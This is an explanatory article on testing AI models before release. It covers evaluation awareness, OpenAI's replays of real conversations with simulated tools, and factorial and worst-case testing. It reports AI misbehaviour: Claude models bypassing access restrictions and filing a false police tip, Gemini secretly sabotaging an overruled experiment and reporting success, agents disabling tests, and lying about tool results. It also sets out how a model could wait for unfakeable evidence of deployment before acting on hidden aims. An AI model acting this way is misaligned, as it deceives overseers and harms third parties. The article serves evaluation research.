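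According to AIAIAI.FYI, the UK AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly compared with the models. Better monitoring would have to show more than how often a model suspects a test, because a model can suspect one and still behave as it otherwise would. But if suspicion is common, a developer can't defend a safety claim by arguing that the model believed the test was real use, and needs evidence of what effect the suspicion had on its behavior.

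### Why the error can go either way

A model that correctly guesses that a test is about safety often looks safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested raised the rate of covert harmful behaviour, and adding that awareness lowered it. Fable 5.2's response to the added line fits this pattern.

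A model that believes a test measures its ability may look less safe, because following a harmful instruction then seems to be the way to pass. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B. Where the model took a request as a test of ability, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than where it took the request as a test of its boundaries. Compliance can also rise because nothing real seems to be at stake, the effect that Abdelnabi and Salem describe in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*

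Capability scores can also be too low or too high. The o3 experiment gave the model a reason to score low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes recognised the web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers, which would have raised its score without showing that it could find the information.

Because the error depends on the guess, a new version of a model can change its test score without changing its behaviour in use. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes grants forbidden refunds, and its failure rate depends on what it takes the request to be:

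| What the agent takes the request to be | Failure rate | Share of test, old version | Share of test, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of safety | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| A test of following instructions | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| A real customer | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The old version fails on 0.1 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 19.2% of test requests, and the new one on 8%. If both take every request in deployment as real, both fail on 10% of them. The shop would then see a large improvement in its tests, but customers would see no change. The test failure rate is above the deployment rate for the old version and below it for the new one, so no fixed correction would work for both.

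### A model that waits for proof

A model with hidden aims could pass a test without recognising it as one. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, describe a model that behaves as if it were being tested until it is sure that it is in real use, and only then acts on its aims. Making tests more realistic doesn't catch such a model, because its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising them. The essay *Deployment Awareness* therefore argues that the ability to recognise tests is less dangerous than it seems, and that the ability to recognise deployment is more worrying.

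The model could look for evidence that testers can't afford to fake. An email from an angry customer costs them almost nothing. Months of consistent correspondence with hundreds of customers, or payments that outside banks confirm, would cost much more. Let p be the probability that the model is in real use, G what it gains by acting then, and L what it loses if it acts in a test. It acts only if

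p × G > (1 − p) × L

If L is 99 times G, the model acts only when p is above 99%. Suppose a certain kind of evidence appears in 10,000 real deployments a year and costs $10,000 to fake. Testers with $1 million can fake it 100 times. When the model sees this evidence, the odds that it is in real use are 100 to 1, so p is just over 99% and it acts. If the cost of faking the evidence falls to $1,000, the testers can fake it 1,000 times. The odds then fall to 10 to 1, p falls to 91%, and the model keeps waiting.

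On these assumptions, a model could pass every test that developers can practically run and still seriously misbehave later. But the model would have to keep the same hidden aims through training, never act on them too early, and know roughly how often each kind of evidence appears in tests and in use. *Deployment Awareness* explicitly makes this last assumption, that the model's beliefs about what it will encounter are reasonably well calibrated.

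Current evidence gives some reason to doubt that models can reliably tell testing, training and deployment apart. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that models may use "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, or switch back and forth about which one they say they are in. In real traffic, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. In none of these cases did the model show awareness that it was deployed. These counts cover only what models wrote down, so they would miss a model that was scheming carefully.

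The evidence also has to reach the model while the model can do harm. An agent with months of memory and access to a company's accounts sees far more of the outside world than a chatbot that begins each conversation afresh. Waiting is also risky for the model, since the developer may replace it before proof arrives. The argument is therefore a weak description of today's ordinary chatbots but a stronger warning about capable agents with long memories. Some of the necessary reasoning has already appeared. Brazilek and Ornament point to GLM-5.3, which sometimes considers how its answers might affect its future training.

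### Evidence that can still count

Realistic tests remain useful against the more common problem of models changing their behaviour when a scenario looks staged. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, reports making scenarios that could not be distinguished from production data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models mistake replayed real conversations for tests about as rarely as they do production traffic.

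For a model that waits for proof, Brazilek and Ornament suggest making deployment look more like a test instead. This would lower p without costing the testers anything for each extra fake. Ivanov also considers suspicion during real use an acceptable by-product. But the proposal could make a model with no hidden aims less careful with real people if the model complies more readily when it thinks nothing is real, as Abdelnabi and Salem found.

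Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in its written output. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe to find patterns of activity linked to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened those patterns to see how the model's behaviour changed. If misbehaviour rises when testers weaken the patterns, the original test result was probably too favourable. These results need careful interpretation because suspicion of a safety test and suspicion of an ability test push behaviour in opposite directions, and suppressing "awareness" as a single quantity may affect the two differently.

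The absence of metagaming from a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. In one test of whether o3 would falsify a log, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or to reason the same way without writing it down. The researchers are still working on a way to distinguish the two. Training a model to produce clean reasoning or clean probe readings could teach it to avoid detection.

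Consistent behaviour makes test results more informative, whatever the model believes. If the shop's agent failed at about the same rate under every reading in the table, it wouldn't matter how often it suspected a test. A consistent model can still be unsafe, as Fable 5.1 was when it cheated more than half the time with or without the added line. But because it was consistent, its bad result was probably a better guide to its behaviour than Fable 5.2's good result was to Fable 5.2's.

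Studying records of ordinary work avoids the need for an artificial scenario. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language model judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions included severe evasion of monitoring or review, and 1.8% included severely misleading claims of success. In sessions from Zhang's organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it, so at least some misbehaviour occurs without elaborate proof to the agent that it is deployed.

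None of these methods covers situations in which a model sees evidence of real deployment that is too hard to fake and has the power to do serious harm. Developers can make these situations rarer by limiting which agents get long memories and control over large payments. For agents that do get them, requiring a second approval that the model can't give itself protects better than another convincing test.

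## Replaying real conversations with a new model before release

Records of ordinary work, like the coding sessions Transluce examined, show how a released model has behaved. A new model has no such records, but its developer usually has plenty from the model it will replace. OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in June 2026, replays those old conversations with the new model and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the results have already informed deployment decisions.

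### How a replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, delete the rest, and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any such failures to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every item on it, and count. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
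5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

A grader here is a language model that decides whether a reply contains a particular failure.

A customer of the invented shop writes that a lamp arrived broken. The old agent asks for a photo, and the customer sends one and asks for a refund. The replay keeps these three messages, deletes the old agent's reply to the refund request and has the new agent decide on the refund.

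The paper writes X → Y for running model X on conversations from model Y, so GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replies to messages people sent to GPT-5.2. For each failure c, the forecast is

r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

where r_c(X) is the failure's rate once X is in use. In the earlier sum for the overall failure rate, a replay measures the new model's rates r(c, s) afresh but keeps the old mix of contexts p(c). Nobody has to list the contexts or estimate their shares, which looked impossible for a general-purpose chatbot, because a random sample already contains them in roughly the right proportions. But the mix has to stay about the same after release, and the replay has to run the new model as the real product would.

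Freezing the graders prevents a change in labeling from being mistaken for a change in the model, but the labels can still be wrong. A grader that misses half of all lies will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates of lying are both half what they should be.

### Three forecasts from four releases

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before replying. This allowed them to make forecasts for the last three models. They tracked 20 types of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

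The sample left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, software that other companies build on the models, and conversations with attached files. It also left out people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use by people who share their data.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set.

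### Predicting whether a failure will rise or fall

OpenAI compared the replays with its Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The company already uses this set in launch decisions, but the set covers only nine of the content failures. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these nine failures changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked failures, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

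Prompts chosen for their difficulty can mislead because their mix of contexts differs from that of real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of help with violent crime in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

The comparison somewhat overstates the replays' advantage, though. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. With extremism left out, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Neither method predicted smaller changes well, with the replays right in 8 of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 9.

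### Predicting how often a failure will occur

The paper measures the error of a forecast by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5, which OpenAI gives as the median across its forecasts. Individual forecasts ranged from very good to very bad. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

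| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay caught a threefold rise in lying about tools, which would have been valuable to know before release. But for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the replay's forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. According to the paper, errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

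On average over all 20 failures, the replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI considers the large changes the most important to forecast. That is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. Selecting the large changes also favours the replay, because a forecast of no change is then always off by a factor of at least 1.5.

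The evidence that replays forecast rates better than the Challenging Prompts do is fairly weak. The replay forecasts made before the release scored better in 7 of 9 categories, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April replay forecasts scored better in 8 categories, but this fell to 6 when the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the Challenging Prompts' estimates. They made this correction after seeing the outcomes, and they advise against treating the corrected result as confirmation, even though its p-value is 0.047.

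The paper attributes part of the forecast error to a fixed bias in the replays. If the bias were the same for both models, a developer could cancel it by multiplying the old model's real rate by the relative change in the simulated rate. Simulated harassment fell from 37.6 with GPT-5.2 to 36.5 with GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. But for non-violent crime, the same correction would change the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4. The bias evidently differs between models for at least some failures.

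### Finding failures nobody expected

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a fixed list of known failures would have missed it. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

This is the only success we can judge the audit by, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches any that appears at least ten times. One past success is weak evidence for that assumption, especially for failures that a model tries to hide.

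### Errors from the environment and from the sample

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay runs the model differently from the real product. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. That removes the difference in messages, so any remaining gap between the replay and real use comes from the environment. For each failure, the total error is then a product:

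forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio is the error from the conversation sample, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can partly cancel each other. If the old conversations double the forecast and a faulty search tool cuts it to a quarter, the forecast will be half the real rate. Fixing only the search tool would then leave the forecast at twice the real rate.

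*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since addressed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do.

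However, the small sample error comes from one pair of similar models, so it doesn't show that old conversations would work as well after a major change to the product. The typical failure rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have been the cause. The researchers had drawn on a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. For the shop, October's messages would be a better guide to November than a whole year's, but a poor guide to the returns after Christmas.

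### Whether a replay looks like a test

A replay should give a model few clues that it is being tested, since a real person wrote the messages. To check this with GPT-5.2, the researchers asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript was a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning behind the replies for explicit statements about being in an alignment test and, more broadly, for metagaming.

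| | Called a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

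The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with homework. OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional tests already avoid being this conspicuous by using real conversations.

The comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that their style isn't its own. A similar comparison in which GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations would show whether this matters.

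### Why live tools are dangerous in a test

Testers can replay a simple chat from its text alone, but an agent's work also depends on files, websites and databases that may have changed since. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may alter what the next one finds. Rebuilding these conditions exactly is often impractical. If testers connect the new model to live systems instead, it can cause real damage during the test.

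Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

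According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police through a web form on July 18. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The task sounds harmless, and a tester who approved it might not have considered that some pages would contain forms that real people read.

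Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company doesn't disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often this happens. Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of past transcripts that began in July. It has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. This protects other people's websites, but Anthropic is now testing its models in a different configuration from the one many customers use.

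### Simulated tool responses

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the new model searches for something or runs a command, the second model writes what the real tool would probably have returned. It has four sources to work from:

- the original run, so that it can repeat the same result for the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that don't need a network
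- a database of real tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator can also use the original run to reproduce real faults, such as a service that briefly stopped responding. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator whose tools always worked would have the same weakness as the shop's dummy database, which always replied.

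The researchers tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each run, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. Another copy of GPT-5.4, the discriminator, received the real and simulated versions in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

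A simulated response can be convincing and still be wrong. If the shop's simulated payment system confirms a refund that the real one would have rejected, the conversation will look normal, but the test won't show what the agent does after a rejection. The discriminator and the simulator were also the same model, so the discriminator may have overlooked errors that another model would notice.

Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own runs gives better evidence. The simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. However, this was the easiest case, because the original run is the best guide when the model does much the same thing again. The original run helps less when a new model acts differently, which is also when new failures are likely to appear. The simulation predicted more misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare these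 predictions with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

The digital bank Nubank uses a simpler version to screen its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation in which the agent decides which tools to call, and tools that would change something return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes. The simulation has caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software for reading tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping it up to date. Nubank uses it to reject bad versions but still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. A small company could reasonably do the same, because a simulator can expose broken software even if it isn't accurate enough to forecast failure rates.

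### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to a developer's private conversations, so OpenAI's researchers repeated the replays with WildChat, a public collection of 1 million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had the newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

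For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44 for WildChat replays, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not enough to settle a close comparison. With two older models included, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, find that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replays at close to its real rate, although the conversations are much older than that behaviour.

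WildChat works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six failures most closely tied to tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to estimate how often a chatbot will produce hateful content, but not how often a coding agent will falsely claim to have finished its work.

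Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. The effect varied by type of failure. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because the grader saw only a confident answer and not the doubts in the reasoning.

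Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which don't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

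Perhaps ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. The judge might also favour models from its own company. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

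The main benefit for outside auditors is a cheap way to check ordinary chatbots that works the same for every company's models. They know roughly how accurate the check is for OpenAI's models only because OpenAI compared the results with its private data. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may represent other companies' users less well. Other developers could show how accurate the check is for their own models by publishing the same comparison. The WildChat conversations also need to be replaced regularly, because the way people use chatbots changes and developers can train their models on anything public.

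### What a replay leaves out

Each replay ends after one reply, so it can't show how users react to the new model, and those reactions can change the mix of contexts after release. The new model also benefits from whatever the old one did earlier in the conversation. Suppose the shop's old agent always asked for an order number and the new one often forgets. Many of the replayed conversations already contain the number, so the new agent will handle them well. Others stop at the customer's first message and may show that the new agent forgot to ask, but not the wrong refund it grants three messages later. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, longer replays did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. That result may hold for short chats but not for agents that work for hours.

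Old conversations may also fail to test new abilities. If the shop lets its new agent order stock, no past customer will have asked for that, so the replay won't reveal mistakes in ordering stock, however many conversations of the same kind are added. The good results for the GPT-5 series came from models with broadly similar abilities and, according to the paper, don't show that the method would still work if a model's abilities expanded suddenly.

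Even where the old conversations are suitable, a random sample misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. On a service with 100 million daily conversations, that failure would occur about ten times a day. Sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for this, could help, but only if the old conversations include something that triggers the failure. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and targeted tests to look for rare, severe harms.

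## Testing across deliberately varied conditions

A replay repeats conditions that past users happened to create. If the shop's payment system never failed during a dispute, the old conversations can't reveal what the new agent would do if it did. Testers can instead create such conditions on purpose. They treat the deployment context as a set of factors, choose two or more levels for each, and run the agent under different combinations. For the shop, the factors might be:

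| Factor | Ordinary level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | Accepts a refusal | Keeps pushing |
| Instructions | Follow the refund policy | Follow the policy and close cases quickly |
| Tools | Order database | Order database and web search |
| Permissions | A person approves each refund | The agent pays refunds itself |
| Tool failures | Payment system always replies | Payment system sometimes times out |
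| Partners | None | A supplier's agent |
| Stakes | $20 order | $2,000 order |

The levels need exact definitions so that others can repeat the test. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), for example, uses three levels for what happens when an agent tries to use a forbidden tool. The system blocks the attempt, allows it after a strong warning and an alert to auditors, or gives only a mild warning.

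### Changing one factor or several

The simplest design changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives models the same prompts and policies with and without tools for transferring money. This isolates the effect of having the tools, but a model without them can't make a forbidden transfer, so the design itself produces part of any difference.

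A lower failure rate may also mean that the agent can do less. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), researchers removed the screenshots that phone agents use to navigate apps. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but more of the agents' behaviour matched neither the safe nor the unsafe actions on the researchers' list.

The main weakness of changing one factor at a time is that it misses failures that need two changes at once. Suppose the shop measures how often customers get the same refund twice:

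| | Payment system always replies | Payment system sometimes times out |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each refund | 0% | 0% |
| The agent pays refunds itself | 0% | 12% |

These are the double refunds that happen when the agent retries after a timeout, and a person would catch them. Testing each change separately would find no failures. A factorial design tests the combinations as well, and so reveals the interaction, which is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other:

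interaction = (12% − 0%) − (0% − 0%) = 12 points

Testing every combination of the shop's seven factors would take 2⁷ = 128 configurations, while changing one factor at a time would take 8. A standard design called an orthogonal array also takes only 8, but each of the four combinations of settings for every pair of factors appears twice, so two configurations would combine timeouts with permission to pay. With 100 conversations per configuration, the shop could compare 400 conversations with 400 for each factor, rather than 100 with 100 when changing one factor at a time. However, the array mixes the effect of one factor with the joint effects of others, so the shop would need further tests to find the cause. It can also miss failures that need three conditions at once.

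*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-by-two design to test how agents respond to safety information. It contains 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to act, for example by uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ by one fact, which makes the action safe or unsafe. When GLM-4.7-Flash was asked for a verdict, its answer was to block 59.4% of the unsafe actions and 0.6% of the safe ones. When left to choose its next step, it took 98.3% of the unsafe actions and all of the safe ones, so its verdicts would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

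They then varied whether the prompt presented the choice as a checkpoint and whether the agent had any options besides acting or stopping. The checkpoint wording made all six models more sensitive to the safety fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points. The effect of the extra options, and its interaction with the wording, differed between models in both size and direction. A developer therefore can't work out a correction on one model and apply it to another.

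The effect of an instruction also depends strongly on the model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents with ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. Another instruction raised the false alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. A company that tests models with one set of instructions and then deploys its choice with another could easily end up with the wrong model.

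### What drives unsafe behaviour

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, varying 12 factors to find out why models act against people's intentions. They built 11 simulated settings where models could misbehave, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They set each factor randomly and independently, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

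Six factors were "strategic", meaning that they affected what a goal-driven model would gain or risk by misbehaving. They included having a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and people's aims, and a threat of replacement. The other six included instructions about acting independently, the date, and irrelevant background material. The researchers estimated all the effects together with a logistic regression:

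ln(odds of misbehaviour) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for each model and setting, and each c is the effect of one factor. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. In 92% of the cases where these two factors had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour. Explicit instructions to consult people, or to avoid actions they would disapprove of, were also among the strongest influences. Strategic factors accounted for about half of the explained variation, but that share depends on which factors the researchers chose.

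The models misbehaved about as often when misbehaving would achieve nothing as when it would achieve something. This is some evidence that they weren't carefully planning for an outcome, though the cues about whether misbehaviour would work were subtler than those about goals and threats. The experiment also can't show whether a goal conflict gives a model a reason to misbehave or just makes the opportunity more noticeable.

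The regression adds up separate effects without interaction terms, so it would describe the shop's double refunds badly. In the few cases where the researchers checked, a fuller version with details specific to each setting explained about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 factors alone often explained much less. Interactions could account for some of the unexplained variation.

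### Why an average is not a forecast

Suppose the shop picks 12 configurations at random from those it might use and runs 1,000 conversations in each. The rates of wrong refunds are 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5 and 11%. Their mean m is 4% and their standard deviation s is 3 points. The 95% interval for the mean is

m ± 2.2 × s/√12 = 4 ± 1.9, or about 2% to 6%

The constant 2.2 comes from Student's t distribution for 12 observations. This interval describes the average over all such configurations. Next month, however, the shop will use one particular new configuration, whose rate will differ from the average. The 95% interval for that rate is

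m ± 2.2 × s × √(1 + 1/12) = 4 ± 6.9, or about −3% to 11%

More testing would narrow the interval for the mean almost to a point. But even with 1,000 configurations, the upper limit for a new configuration would still be about 10%, because the configurations really differ.

The calculation assumes that the new configuration comes from the same population as the 12, that the 12 are independent, and that rates follow a bell curve. The last assumption is wrong, because the lower limit of −3% is impossible. A bell curve suits small rates better on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which Järviniemi and colleagues also use. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. If the shop converts its 12 rates to log-odds, calculates the interval and converts back, the result is about 0.5% to 17%, so the simpler method understated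 the risk. A configuration with no failures has no finite log-odds. If there is one, the shop should instead fit a logistic model to the raw counts.

Real configurations can differ far more than these. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B misbehaved in 7,107 of 7,118 runs in one setting and in none of 3,538 runs in another. Its average over all the settings is of little use for predicting how it would behave in a new one.

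The shop can check its forecasts by building a prediction from, say, eight of the 12 configurations and seeing how well it fits the other four. It has to hold out whole configurations, because conversations from the same configuration share its peculiarities. Closely related configurations should also stay together. The 11 settings in the AISI experiment came from only six basic scenarios, so a strict check would hold out every version of a scenario at once. If the shop changes its agent after seeing the held-out results, it needs new configurations for the next check.

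Good held-out results support a claim about the failure rate in similar new configurations, but not in a configuration with a tool that no test included. To compare two versions of its agent, the shop should run both in the same configurations and analyse the 12 differences in failure rate. These differences may vary much less than the rates themselves, since a difficult configuration is usually difficult for both versions.

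### Searching for the worst case

Random configurations may miss the worst one, so testers also search for it directly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for scenarios in which agents do serious harm. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced a file with zeros so that a training step had no effect, then reported success.

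Ten of the other models never hid any interference, but with only 20 runs each, any one of them could still hide it in up to 14% of runs of this scenario. Lynch and colleagues had also developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would affect it. The researchers therefore warn against using the results to rank models.

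Like other tests, a search can find a failure but can't rule one out, and it doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. It can set an upper bound on the failure rate only if it covers every condition the agent could face. If software restricts the shop's agent to eight configurations and each has no failures in 1,000 representative conversations, the shop can be 95% confident that all eight failure rates are below about 0.5%.

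Searching for misbehaviour can also mislead testers about its causes, which Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose testers threaten a model with replacement, see no misbehaviour, and reword the scenario until some appears. If they then remove the threat and the misbehaviour decreases, the threat may still not have been the cause, because they chose the wording for producing misbehaviour with the threat present. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried out changes on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

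### Estimating rare failures

Testers can study risky conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. Suppose timeouts affect 1% of the shop's real conversations. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 of them. The shop instead tests 500 conversations with timeouts, of which 50 fail, and 500 without, of which none fail. Reweighting gives

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%

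This supports a claim about the overall rate if the 1% share is right. But even with no failures in 500 ordinary conversations, the failure rate in such conversations could be 0.6%, which would add about six times as much to the overall rate as the timeouts do. Ordinary conditions therefore still need thorough testing when other conditions are oversampled. The unweighted rate can also be badly misleading. The AISI researchers included a goal conflict in 75% of their samples to see more misbehaviour, so the 21% of samples that contained misbehaviour does not estimate how often it happens in use.

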